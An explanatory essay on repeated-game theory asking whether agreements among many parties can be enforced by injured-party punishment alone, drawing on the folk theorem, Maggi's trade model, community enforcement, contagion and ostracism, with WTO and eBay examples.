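# Can multilateral agreements be enforced when only the injured party may punish a breach?

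## The problem and its basic terms

A self-enforcing agreement is one that the parties keep because each of them would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. No court or police force compels them to keep it. Most agreements between states have to work this way, as do many between firms whose contracts no court will enforce and many between software agents that trade with one another. Somebody has to impose the loss that deters a breach, and often the only candidate is the injured party, meaning the party that the breach harms directly. When only the injured party responds, economists call it bilateral enforcement; a plainer name is injured-party punishment. The question is whether agreements among many parties can last when this is the only punishment.

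Antigua and Barbuda ran into the difficulty after winning a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against the United States, whose laws kept Antiguan gambling websites out of the American market. The usual remedy is for the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Antigua told the WTO arbitrator that higher tariffs would make imports more expensive for its own citizens, and that restricting most American services would have virtually no effect on the United States. The arbitrator found the argument plausible for services and made no finding on goods. The WTO allowed Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights instead, but Antigua sought a settlement rather than use that permission. By January 2025 it had received no payment, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025).

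The phrase "only the injured party may punish" has three readings that are easily confused. It can mean that the rules allow nobody else to retaliate, as when the WTO authorised only Antigua to do so. It can mean that nobody else is able to punish. For example, a buyer who receives a shoddy shipment may be the only person who knows it was shoddy, or the only one who trades with the seller and so has anything to withhold. Or it can mean that nobody else is willing to punish. Bystanders may have the right and the means but stay out of it, because punishing is burdensome and they benefit from the better behaviour that follows whoever does the punishing (economists call this second-order free riding).

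The three readings call for different remedies. Amending a treaty to let every member retaliate won't help if the other members never learn of the breach, and they may know all about it and prefer to keep trading, in which case publicity won't help either. The same obstacles can stop the injured party. Antigua had permission to retaliate but, by its own account, lacked a tariff that would hurt. Under all three readings, though, the violator has to fear only the loss that a single party can impose. A simple model shows how large that loss has to be to deter a breach.

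### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two parties each promise to do something for the other in every period, such as opening a market, sharing data or leaving a fishing ground alone. Keeping the promise lowers a party's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, where b > c > 0. One party's payoffs in a single period are as follows, with the values for c = 1 and b = 3 in brackets.

| | Partner keeps its promise | Partner breaks its promise |
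|---|---|---|
| **Party keeps its promise** | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| **Party breaks its promise** | b (3) | 0 (0) |

If the parties meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaking its promise, because breaking saves c whatever the other does. So both break, and each gets 0 when it could have had 2.

Repetition changes the result, because a partner can now respond to what happened last time. It changes nothing, however, if both parties know exactly when the relationship will end. FAO's *The role of decentralized punishment*, a text from the United Nations food and agriculture agency, sets out the argument. In the last period nobody has a future to protect, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in the last period anyway, good behaviour in the period before it buys nothing, so both cheat then as well, and the reasoning runs back to the first day. Cooperation needs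 a relationship that is open-ended, or at least one whose last period nobody can name in advance. (There is an exception. In a long game with a fixed end, a small suspicion that the other party is the type to reciprocate regardless can be enough to keep both cooperating until near the end.)

A party tempted to cheat has to compare a gain today with losses later, and for that it needs an exchange rate between periods. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 1 is worth δ if it comes next period and δ² if it comes the period after, so a steady payoff of x in every period from now on is worth

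x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ).

A low δ can reflect impatience or doubt that the relationship will last, since both reduce the weight given to future payoffs in the same way. If a government values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that the agreement will still exist by then, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The simplest threat is a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: keep the promise until somebody cheats, then never keep it again. Suppose both parties follow it. A party that keeps its promise forever gets b − c in every period, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). A party that cheats today gets b today, because its partner has not yet reacted, and 0 in every period after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

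(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

This is the enforcement condition for two parties. Equivalently, the promise holds if c ≤ δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). The left side is what a party saves by cheating once, and the right side is the discounted value of the b − c it then loses in every later period.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the condition is δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 1/3, honesty is worth 2/(2/3) = 3, the same as cheating, so the party is indifferent. At δ = 1/2, honesty is worth 4, so the party keeps its promise. At δ = 1/5, honesty is worth only 2.5, so the party cheats.

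In this model, the injured party would carry out the threat, because once both sides expect no further cooperation, giving up c would bring it nothing in return. No punishment in the game is harsher than grim trigger, since a party can always secure at least 0 by withholding too. So no other scheme of withholding can sustain a promise when δ is below c/b. The change at the threshold is abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma in which the only equilibrium below δ = 1/2 is for both players to defect in every period, while at δ = 1/2 there are many others.

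Grim trigger is a poor model of diplomacy in that a single mistake ends the relationship for good. Tit for tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, copes with mistakes little better, because one accidental breach between two parties who both play it sets off an endless series of retaliations. FAO derives the same ratio c/b as the threshold for tit for tat, in this case for the probability that the game continues for another round.

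The two parties can have different costs and benefits, so each has to pass the test separately. A party whose cost of keeping its promise is 1 and who values its partner's promise at 1.1 needs a δ of about 0.91. If it values its partner's promise at less than 1, it will cheat however patient it is, because it would rather have no agreement than keep this one. Antigua's complaint was roughly that the United States stood to lose very little from anything Antigua could withhold.

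### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is the general result for repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It got its name because game theorists knew of it before anyone published a proof. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing on its own. According to the theorem, if the parties are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure against the others' worst efforts can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

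Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version that needs only simple threats. If every party prefers an outcome to what they would get in some equilibrium of the one-off game, sufficiently patient parties can sustain that outcome by agreeing to play that equilibrium permanently after any breach. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is the familiar case. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to outcomes that require harsher punishments, which may also hurt the punishers.

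Such threats raise the problem of who makes the punishers punish. In one example, a party that holds its partner's payoff to 0 must itself accept −2 per period. In older proofs, a party that failed to punish faced a longer punishment, which had to be backed by a still longer one. This works if the parties value the future as much as the present. It fails with discounting, because distant penalties weigh too little to offset the growing losses from imposing them. In Fudenberg and Maskin's simpler solution for two players, both sides punish each other for a fixed number of periods after a breach and then return to cooperation. Any lapse during the punishment restarts it. The injured party accepts its losses because punishing is the quickest way back to the agreement.

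With three or more players, the proof instead has all the others punish the violator and then gives each of them a small bonus for taking part. This works only if the punishers can be rewarded without also rewarding the violator. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which all three always receive the same payoff, and there the theorem fails. Even where it holds, the proof relies on punishment by parties the breach did not harm, which injured-party punishment rules out. The many-player folk theorem is therefore not a reason to think that retaliation by victims alone can sustain a treaty. Nava (2015), in the survey *Repeated Games and Networks*, credits Kandori and Ellison with showing in the 1990s that, among players who meet in changing pairs, collective punishment can sustain efficient cooperation where bilateral punishment fails.

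Whether there are two parties or twenty, the theorem shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium. It gives no reason to expect that the parties will reach it. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* point out that mutual cheating in every period is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a party loses by keeping its promise if the other side will never keep its own. Many other equilibria lie between these two. FAO describes a group in which everyone keeps contributing as long as no more than one member defects, so one member can defect forever while the others continue to cooperate.

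The theorem can sensibly be read, as FAO does following the economist David Kreps, as describing the agreements that parties could enforce if they negotiated beforehand. Negotiators still have to pick one and convince each other that they mean it. The enforcement condition is therefore better at ruling agreements out than at ruling them in, since the promise will not hold if δ is below c/b and only might hold if δ is above it.

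### Withdrawing, paying to punish, and noticing

In the model, the injured party punishes by withdrawing cooperation, which saves that party c. Much of what people ordinarily call punishment instead requires the punisher to give something up to inflict a loss.

CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes an experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter that compared two ways of punishing free riders in 16 cities. Players in small groups, typically of four, received $20 in each of ten rounds and chose how much to put into a common pool. Every dollar in the pool paid $0.40 to each member. If the other three put in $10 each, a player who matched them ended the round with $26, and a player who put in nothing ended it with $32. At first, players could punish a free rider only by ceasing to contribute themselves. Average contributions began fairly high and declined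 over the ten rounds in every city. Players were then allowed to pay $1 to impose a $3 fine on a member of their choice, and most players contributed more. In Melbourne, where the average had dropped below $2 without fines, it rose from $8 to $16 with them.

Part of the explanation is presumably aim. A member who stops contributing hurts the whole group, including those who behaved well, whereas a fine lands on one person. Between two parties, withdrawal has no such defect, since only the violator is on the receiving end. (The experiment compares tools and not punishers: a free rider in a common pool harms every other member, so nobody who imposed a fine was a mere bystander.)

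Costly punishment also has a weakness, because the punisher loses immediately and gains only if behaviour improves later. Retaliatory tariffs have features of both types. Legally, the injured country withdraws a concession, but its own consumers then pay more for imports. Antigua argued that this cost would have exceeded the damage to the United States.

All of this assumes that the injured party notices a breach at once. If it notices only after k periods, the violator collects b in each of those periods before the punishment starts, and the same calculation gives δᵏ ≥ c/b instead of δ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, a delay of two periods raises the required discount factor from 0.33 to about 0.58, and a delay of five periods raises it to about 0.80. Slow detection can therefore make an agreement unenforceable even when the punishment is as severe as the game allows.

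Noticing harm is also easier than knowing who caused it. FAO observes that a fish catch may fall because of overfishing, destructive gear or a shift in ocean currents. A group can respond to the fall by letting every member fish more. This doesn't require identifying a culprit, but it hurts innocent members and will sometimes happen when nobody cheated. An injured party that wants to punish a particular violator must know who it was, and must convince the others if it wants them to join in. Ben-Porath and Kahneman, whose 1996 result Nava summarises, studied games in which players see only some of the others' actions and publicly announce what they saw. They found that very patient players can sustain the full range of folk-theorem outcomes if at least two others observe each player. The second observer lets the group penalise conflicting reports. A victim who is the only witness can still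 stop cooperating, but cannot show the others that it had cause.

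## When punishment by the injured party is enough

If everyone learns of every breach at once and stops cooperating with the violator, the violator has more to lose than if only the injured party responded. This often deters more breaches. But when every pair of parties has agreed to the same terms, the injured party alone could deter all the same breaches.

Four small examples, with illustrative numbers, show where the difference comes from. In all of them, punishment is permanent, as under grim trigger, and a party's gains from its separate agreements add up. The examples also make the large assumption that bystanders respond when they hear of a breach. The table shows the minimum discount factor δ at which a party will keep its promises.

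| Case | Only the injured party responds | Others respond too |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pairs | δ ≥ 1/3 | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| A lopsided pair | no δ is high enough | δ ≥ 5/9 |
| A ring | no δ is high enough | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Rare meetings | δ ≥ 5/6 | δ ≥ 1/3 |

### Identical pairs

Suppose a party deals with each of ten partners in every period, and keeping a promise lowers its maker's payoff by c = 1 and raises the other side's by b = 3. If only the injured party responds to a breach, the two-party model applies to each pair, and the promise holds when δ ≥ c/b = 1/3.

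Now let all ten partners respond to a breach against any one of them. A party that breaks a single promise saves 1 and then loses 2 per period in each of ten relationships, or 20 in all. Even at δ = 0.2, losing 20 in every later period is equivalent to losing 20 × 0.2/0.8 = 5 today, so breaking one promise is a bad bargain. But a party that is about to lose all ten partners anyway has no reason to honour the other nine promises in the meantime. If it breaks all ten it saves 10, which is twice what it loses. With n partners the enforcement condition is

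nc ≤ δn(b − c)/(1 − δ),

and the n cancels, which leaves δ ≥ c/b again. Pooling the punishments multiplies the penalty by ten and the temptation by ten.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, obtained this irrelevance result for firms. Economists had long suspected that firms competing in several markets could keep prices high more easily, because a price cut in one market could bring retaliation in all of them. Suppose two firms share a market and each earns 5 per period as long as both hold their price. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes almost the whole joint profit of 10 for one period, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. Holding the price is worth 5/(1 − δ), so it is the better choice when δ ≥ 1/2. If the firms also share a second, identical market and threaten retaliation in both, a firm that cheats will cheat in both.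 It gains almost 20, while holding the price is worth 10/(1 − δ), so the threshold is still 1/2. Contact across markets helps collusion only where the markets or the firms differ in some relevant way, since the firms can then use spare deterrence in one market to support higher prices in another.

The number of parties is therefore no obstacle in itself. Wolitzky (2022), in the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that when everyone observes everything, the discount factor that a simple threat of permanent non-cooperation requires does not depend on the size of the group. (He adds that such complete information is a strong assumption for a small group and an even less realistic one for a large group.)

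The irrelevance result depends on two features of the example. One is that a violator can break all its promises in the same period, before anyone reacts. If it could break only one promise at a time, the threat of losing all ten partners would deter it at any δ above 1/21. The other is that losses simply add up. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (Spagnolo, 1999) considers firms that value extra profit less the more they already have, which can result from taxes or managers' pay schemes. Cheating in every market at once brings high profits now and low profits later. Such a firm dislikes that pattern, so contact in several markets makes cheating less tempting.

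### A lopsided pair

Suppose A has agreements with B and C. Each period, A loses 4 by keeping its promise to B and gains 3 from what B does in return. A loses 1 by keeping its promise to C and gains 6 from what C does in return.

B alone can never make A keep its promise to B, because A would be better off by 1 per period with no agreement between them. But A keeps its promise to C at any δ above 1/6, so C could threaten A with a much larger loss than C needs to protect its own interests.

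If B and C both respond to any breach, A will either break both promises or keep both. Breaking both saves 5 today and forfeits 9 − 5 = 4 in every later period, so A keeps its word when 5 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 5/9. C's punishment is more than enough to deter a breach against C alone, and the excess makes up for the shortfall in B's.

A would still prefer to have only the agreement with C, which would give it 5 per period, while the two agreements together give it 4. It accepts the pair because C, in effect, refuses to deal with anyone who cheats B. C is therefore making A accept a term that A would drop if it could, not just helping A keep to a bargain it likes. The pair holds only if C would really give up a profitable relationship with A because A cheated B.

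C's ability to enforce the promises is also limited. If C's cooperation were worth 1.5 to A instead of 6, A would give up 5 by keeping the two promises and get back 4.5, so B and C could not enforce them even by acting together.

### A ring

Next, suppose A owes something to B, B owes something to C, and C owes something to A. Keeping a promise lowers its maker's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, so each party gains 2 per period if all three keep their word. But if A cheats B, B has nothing to withhold, because B does nothing for A. The same is true of C when B cheats and of A when C cheats. Punishment by victims alone therefore cannot sustain any part of this arrangement, even though the parties are alike and all of them benefit from it.

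C does have something A wants. If C stops serving A as soon as A cheats B, then A gets 3 in the period of the breach and nothing afterwards, whereas honesty would give it 2 per period. A party in an ordinary pair faces the same choice, so the threshold is again δ ≥ 1/3.

C must learn promptly of a breach that doesn't directly involve it. If C finds out only because B stops serving it after being cheated, the threshold rises to about 0.58, the same as in a pair with a two-period delay.

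### Rare meetings

In the last case every pair has a balanced bargain, but the pairs seldom meet. In every period, each of the eleven parties deals with one other, chosen at random. Promises again cost 1 and are worth 3.

Suppose A cheats B and only B responds. A loses 2 whenever it meets B again, which happens in one period in ten, so its expected loss is 0.2 per period. The condition is 1 ≤ 0.2δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 5/6. If all ten respond and everyone knows what A did, A loses 2 in every later period and the threshold falls to 1/3. (These figures ignore the fact that eleven parties cannot all pair off at once. If one, chosen at random, sits out each period, the thresholds are 11/13 and 11/31, or about 0.85 and 0.35.) With a hundred possible partners instead of ten, δ would have to be at least about 0.98 if only the victim responded, while the threshold for a collective response would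 stay at 1/3.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) calls retaliation by the victim "personal enforcement" and punishment by others "community enforcement". One of his two main results is a folk theorem for communities whose members each carry a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes systematically with their conduct.

A label helps because a stranger needs to know very little to punish a violator. In the example, suppose a party that cheats carries a bad label for one period, and whoever meets it in that period can withhold cooperation without getting a bad label. At δ = 1/2, the violator loses 2 × 1/2 = 1 in present value from one period of exclusion, which equals what it saved by cheating. It would lose only 0.2 from the victim's permanent refusal to cooperate.

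Ratings on the online marketplace eBay work in much the same way. Buyers and sellers there often deal with each other only once, as Wolitzky notes, so a disappointed buyer has no future business to withdraw. The buyer can instead warn the seller's future customers by leaving a bad rating. However, a seller with a ruined rating may be able to rejoin under a new name, in which case the bad rating can't leave the seller worse off than a newcomer.

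Kandori's other main result is an example in which cooperation survives even though each party knows only its own experience. Defection spreads from partner to partner until it hurts the original violator. This takes longer in a large group, so the parties must be more patient for cooperation to survive.

### Maggi's model of trade cooperation

In *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, Maggi (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to trade, examining what the WTO can contribute when it has no power to enforce agreements. One possibility is that it tells third countries about breaches they would otherwise miss. Anyone can look up a tariff, but outsiders find it harder to judge whether a safety requirement is a disguised trade barrier. Trade agreements also let a country raise tariffs in special circumstances, such as a surge of imports, and outsiders may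 not know whether those circumstances exist.

The model has three countries. Each pair trades two goods that the third country neither produces nor wants, so a tariff between two of them does not divert trade to the third. Each government sets tariffs to maximise its own citizens' welfare. A moderate tariff raises that welfare because foreign exporters cut their prices and so bear part of the tariff. But all three countries would be better off under free trade than when each sets the tariff that suits it best, so they face a three-player prisoner's dilemma, which they play repeatedly with no fixed end.

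The three countries are arranged in a triangle. Each is a net importer in its trade with the neighbour on its right and a net exporter with the neighbour on its left. Maggi calls a country the more powerful of a pair if it loses less from a trade war between the two, or even gains from one. Here the net importer is more powerful because it has more of the other country's goods to tax. So each country is more powerful than one neighbour and less powerful than the other, and none is more powerful overall.

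For any agreed set of tariffs, let G stand for what a country gains in one period by cheating a neighbour, and L for what it loses in every later period once that pair has gone back to trade-war tariffs. The subscripts r and l mark the neighbours on the right and the left. If third countries never hear of breaches, the agreement has to pass a separate test in each relationship:

Gᵣ ≤ δLᵣ/(1 − δ) and Gₗ ≤ δLₗ/(1 − δ).

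Now add an institution that announces every breach honestly and without delay, and let both neighbours punish a breach against either. As with the identical pairs, a country that means to cheat will cheat both. A single test replaces the two:

Gᵣ + Gₗ ≤ δ(Lᵣ + Lₗ)/(1 − δ).

Tariffs that pass both separate tests always pass the combined test, because it is the sum of the two, but tariffs that pass the combined test can fail one of the separate ones. A country may have little to fear from the neighbour on its right and much more from the one on its left, and under the combined test the surplus can make up the shortfall. Informing third parties relaxes the constraint only in this way. If trade within each pair is balanced, the two separate tests are identical, the combined test is the same inequality multiplied by two, and the institution makes no difference to enforcement. (Bendor and Mookherjee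 showed in 1990, for a different application, that third-party sanctions add nothing in a symmetric game of this type.) Small imbalances bring small gains, which may not be worth having if keeping everyone informed costs more than letting each pair watch itself.

The best agreement also depends on who may punish. When only the injured party punishes, the weaker country in each pair has to make the larger tariff cut, since it cannot make the stronger one do more. With third-party punishment, the best agreement reduces both tariffs by the same proportion, which takes more off the stronger country's tariff because it started higher.

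In the extreme case, the ring, each country imports only from the right and exports only to the left. With the linear demand curves in Maggi's proofs and δ = 1/2, countries with balanced trade can hold their tariffs down to 20% of the trade-war level, whether or not third countries join in the punishment. Countries in the ring can also reach 20% if third countries punish, but otherwise they cannot reduce tariffs at all.

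#### Side payments

One side of each pair gains too little, and payments can fix this only if δ is high enough. In the ring, B could pay A an amount Y per period for keeping its promise, which would give B something to withhold. A keeps its promise if Y ≥ 1/δ. But nobody can force B to pay, and B, which receives 3, will do so only if Y ≤ 3δ. Both conditions can hold only when δ² ≥ 1/3, or δ is at least about 0.58. At δ = 1/2, A would need at least 2, and B would pay no more than 1.5.

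Maggi proves more generally that payments are an imperfect substitute for third-party punishment because the payments must also be self-enforcing. In the ring, paying 2 would split the gains equally, but it is not the best payment because B would keep it up only if δ were at least 2/3. In the tariff model with δ = 1/2, payments lower the tariff to about 64% of the trade-war level, while third-party punishment lowers it to 20%.

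#### How much third parties need to do

Third parties can do this with fairly mild sanctions. Maggi shows that once the injured party is punishing as hard as it can, third countries need to punish only for a limited time, and only when a stronger country cheats a weaker one. Take the lopsided pair above with δ = 0.6. If A cheats only B, it saves 4 at once and 1 in every later period, worth 5.5 in total. C can more than offset that gain by suspending cooperation with A for three periods, since A then loses about 5.9. If there are many third countries, each needs to contribute only a very small share of the punishment.

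Milder sanctions are also better once the model allows for error. If countries occasionally mistake an honest partner for a cheat, they will punish some innocent countries. And if imposing sanctions costs a bystander slightly more than it costs the victim, it makes sense to ask as little of bystanders as possible.

A government might refuse to cooperate with the investigation to escape punishment. In the model, this does not help if the institution can announce the refusal, because the other governments can then treat it as a breach. The argument fails if a government can withhold documents unnoticed.

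#### How far the model carries over

If δ is close to 1, free trade is sustainable with or without punishment by third parties. Maggi doubts that δ is this high in practice, because countries are slow to respond to one another's trade policies. He also considers only punishments that return countries to trade-war tariffs. He expects that harsher punishments would not change the comparison, but he leaves the question open.

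Maggi cites as evidence eight disputes from 1949 to 1995, most of them under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. In each, a stronger country gave way to a weaker one. For example, Australia complied after Chile complained about a fertiliser subsidy, and the United States withdrew a textile quota a few months after Costa Rica challenged it. Maggi suggests that the stronger countries feared for their reputation among the other members. But he picked these cases because they ended this way, so they cannot show how often strong countries comply. They also cannot separate concern for reputation from other motives, such as pressure from importers at home. Maggi calls the cases anecdotal and acknowledges that no one had yet observed explicit sanctions by the membership as a whole. The closest case he mentions is a 1951 threat of such sanctions against the United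 States over dairy quotas that mostly hurt the Netherlands.

### Conditions under which the victim's response suffices

Punishment by the injured party is enough when each promise meets the enforcement condition even when we count only what the victim of that breach can take away. Third parties can make a difference when some promises fail this test but the violator's gains and losses pass it when added together. If the total also fails, no one can enforce the agreement by withdrawing cooperation, and the parties have to promise less or find another penalty.

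A promise is enforceable on its own only if the victim's cooperation is worth enough to the violator and the two meet often enough for its withdrawal to hurt. The less often they meet, the more that cooperation must be worth. At δ = 1/2, a party that deals with its victim in every period keeps its promise if the victim's cooperation is worth at least twice what the promise costs. If they deal with each other one period in ten, it has to be worth at least eleven times as much as the promise costs. An unequal bargain can therefore survive between parties that deal with each other often and fail between parties that rarely do. Nava cites 1995 work by Harrington in which relationships with frequent dealings support those with infrequent ones.

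The violator must also be unable to replace the victim easily. This condition often fails in trade, though Maggi leaves that possibility out of his main model for simplicity. If one country closes its market to a violator, the violator will sell some of the goods elsewhere. Suppose that losing either of two partners would reduce its payoff by 2 per period, but that it can recover 1 by selling more to the remaining partner. With c = 1, a victim acting alone can deter a breach only if δ ≥ 1/2. If both partners close their markets, the violator recovers nothing and loses the full 4, and the threshold falls to 1/3. Third parties help here even though every pair is balanced, so balance is enough only when the relationships are separate.

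Finally, the victim must be able to punish the cheat without also hurting its other partners. When its conduct affects all its partners alike, as a contribution to a common pool does, punishing one of them can disrupt cooperation with the rest, as Nava explains. Suppose a party must cooperate with all ten of its partners or with none, at a cost of 1 each. Nine of them give it 3 apiece, and the tenth has begun to cheat. If the party tolerates the cheating, it earns 27 − 10 = 17 per period, which at δ = 1/2 is worth 34 in total. If it stops cooperating, it gets 27 once and then nothing, because the nine honest partners respond by stopping too. It therefore does better to tolerate the cheating, and the tenth partner can foresee that it won't be punished.

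## Why anyone else would punish

The lopsided pair and the ring become enforceable only if C punishes A for a breach that didn't harm C. But C may lose a profitable relationship by cutting A off, and most of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose a member of a group of ten loses 2 by refusing to deal with a violator, and the refusal makes promises throughout the group a little safer, which is worth 0.5 to each member. Each refusal brings the group 5 for a loss of 2, so the members would all like everyone to refuse. But a member who refuses loses 2 and gets back only 0.5, while a member who keeps dealing with the violator loses nothing and still benefits from the others' refusals. This second-order free riding has the same structure as free riding on a common pool, except that the members fail to contribute punishment. A solution has to give C its own reason to punish, or give the job to someone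 who has one.

### Contagion

Under one rule, everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defection stops cooperating with everybody from then on. This rule produces the spreading defection in Kandori's example, and it doesn't require anyone to identify a violator or decide to help a victim. If A cheats B, B has a selfish reason to defect on its next partner, because in a prisoner's dilemma defecting saves c whatever the partner does.

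The breakdown spreads quickly. If 1,000 parties pair off at random in each period, the number of defectors roughly doubles every period at first. Starting with A and B, defection reaches half the group in eight or nine periods and nearly everyone in about twelve. In a group of a million, this takes only about ten more periods.

If B is patient, it may still prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating for a while, since defecting speeds up a collapse that will hurt B too. Glenn Ellison found a way around this in 1994. As Wolitzky explains it, defecting becomes more attractive as more of the others defect. So if the punishment is just mild enough to leave a party indifferent about starting a breakdown, the party will prefer to spread one that has already begun. One way to make the punishment milder is to restart cooperation occasionally, on a random signal that everyone sees.

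The argument depends on defection being the better choice whatever the partner does. *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2010) shows how it can fail otherwise. In the paper's example, sellers choose whether to make a good product or a poor one, and buyers choose between an expensive version and a cheap one. The expensive version is worth buying only from a seller who has made a good product. A buyer who has just been cheated is supposed to punish the next seller by buying the cheap version. But in a large market the next seller is almost certainly honest, so the expensive version is still the better purchase, and buying the cheap one would only turn another seller dishonest. The buyer therefore doesn't start the punishment. Deb and González-Díaz restore the punishment by delaying the response to early breaches. When the time comes to punish, a cheated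 buyer can believe that the breaches began long ago and that many others are about to punish too.

Contagion also spreads after an accidental breach exactly as it does after a deliberate one. If each of 1,000 parties defects by mistake once in 1,000 periods on average, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake in each period. Under the permanent version of the rule, nearly the whole group will have stopped cooperating about a dozen periods after the first mistake. Ellison's restarts limit the damage, and with them a group of a given size can tolerate errors that are rare enough. But as Wolitzky points out, it doesn't follow that a growing group can tolerate a constant rate of error per party.

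### Why large groups need names and records

Like accidents, members who always cheat can undermine cooperation. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya considered a large group whose members cannot recognise one another and each have a small chance of being someone who cheats whatever the consequences. They found that cooperation among the other members almost disappears, however patient they are.

In a group of 10,000 where each member has a 1% chance of being an incorrigible cheat, there will be about 100 such cheats, give or take ten. A normal member who cheats in every period has the same effect on the group as one more incorrigible cheat. Since the others must tolerate chance variation in the number of cheats anyway, one more barely changes how they behave. The member keeps the gain from cheating and hardly affects the cooperation it receives. Every other normal member can reason the same way.

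Punishment therefore has to fall on particular parties, and others must be able to recognise them. Recognition isn't enough if each pair meets rarely and each party relies only on its own experience. A party sees what one partner does in each period, so keeping track of 1,000 others takes about 1,000 periods. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a penalty that far in the future has about 0.00004 times the weight of the same penalty today.

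Gossip can solve this problem. If partners tell each other at every meeting what they think of everybody else, news of a breach can spread as fast as contagion did. After twelve periods it has reached nearly all of the 1,000 members, and a penalty at that point still counts for 0.89 of an immediate one. The information exchanged at each meeting grows with the group, and Wolitzky concludes that large groups probably need much richer information than the early models of contagion assumed.

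Punishment by the injured party works better when a few parties always cheat, provided that each pair meets often, because each party can stop dealing with those cheats and keep cooperating with the rest.

### Defect for deviate

Once a group keeps records, it can punish those who fail to punish. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, argue that this makes the third-party problem, as legal scholars usually describe it, an illusion. Those scholars tend to use the example of tit for tat, which gives C no reason to act when A cheats only B. Mahoney and Sanchirico instead propose "def-for-dev" (short for "defect for deviate"), in which a party defects against anyone who has deviated from the rule, and sparing a deviator also counts as a deviation.

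Suppose C could earn 2 by dealing with A this period. If it does, everyone refuses to deal with C for the next three periods, and C loses the 2 it would have earned in each. At δ = 0.6 that loss is worth 2 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216), or about 2.35 today, so C turns A away. If the exclusion lasted only two periods, the loss would be 1.92 and C would deal with A. D, who has to turn C away if C breaks the rule, faces the same calculation. The same penalty works at every level, so punishments don't have to get ever longer, as they do in the older folk theorems. C also doesn't have to disapprove of what A did. *Norms in Law and Economics* cites Mahoney and Sanchirico for the point that third-party enforcement can in theory be a mere convention.

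However, the rule requires a lot of knowledge. To someone who hasn't heard what A did, C's refusal to deal with A looks like a breach by C. D can tell the difference only if it knows A's record. If A's offence was itself a refusal to deal with somebody, D has to know that party's record as well. If D lacks any of this information, it may punish C for following the rule.

Mahoney and Sanchirico raise a different worry, which they call the counterfactual problem. C fears punishment only if it expects the others to follow the rule, and it must still expect this just after A has broken it. C could attribute a single breach to a mistake. But if C then sees D and E still dealing with A, it has good reason to think that nobody will punish it for doing the same. Mahoney and Sanchirico conclude that law is necessary to sustain a cooperative equilibrium as well as to help people reach one, but that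 solution is unavailable to parties with no court.

### Ostracism and the silent victim

Somebody has to report the breach, but Ali and Miller (2016) show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that a victim may do better by keeping quiet if the community expels violators permanently.

The example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and the third person sees neither when they meet nor what they do. At each meeting, both choose an effort level a, which lowers the payoff of the person making the effort by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both make the effort, each gains a. If only one shirks, the shirker gets a + a², so the temptation to shirk is a². Each pair meets λ times per unit of time on average, and everyone discounts the future at rate r, so future cooperation with one partner is worth λa/r. If only Bob would punish her, Ann works when a² ≤ λa/r, or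 a ≤ λ/r.

Suppose λ/r = 1, so that a pair on its own can sustain an effort of 1. If Carol automatically learned of any breach between Ann and Bob, Ann would have two relationships to lose, and all three could sustain an effort of 2.

Now suppose that Ann has cheated Bob, and that Carol, whom Bob meets next, will learn of it only if he tells her. If he tells her, they will both shun Ann forever. Bob and Carol will then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 1. Telling the truth is worth 1 to Bob today and 1 in future meetings, or 2 in all. If he says nothing, Carol will put in an effort of 2, and he can shirk and collect 2 + 4 = 6. He therefore prefers to cheat Carol. The same is true at any effort above 1, so permanent ostracism achieves no more than punishment by the injured party alone.

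Bob is willing to punish Ann, but once she is gone he has less to lose by cheating Carol, and Carol doesn't know this. If Ann will eventually return, Bob has a future with her that he could lose by cheating Carol, since he may still be an outcast when Ann is readmitted. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can do better than permanent ostracism in a group of four or more if the members are patient enough or the group is large enough. In their construction each violator returns at a separate random time, and readmitting everyone at once would remove the advantage over bilateral punishment.

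Another remedy is to make the meetings public. If everyone knows that Ann and Bob met on Tuesday, and they can prove what happened, Bob's silence about Tuesday shows that he is hiding something. Permanent ostracism then works. It still fails if they can prove only the date, because both would prefer to claim that all went well.

In this model Bob does not fear Ann, but real victims may fear retaliation. Wolitzky cites research on eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings soon after the buyer's, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay switched to a system where only sellers are rated, probably because of such retaliation.

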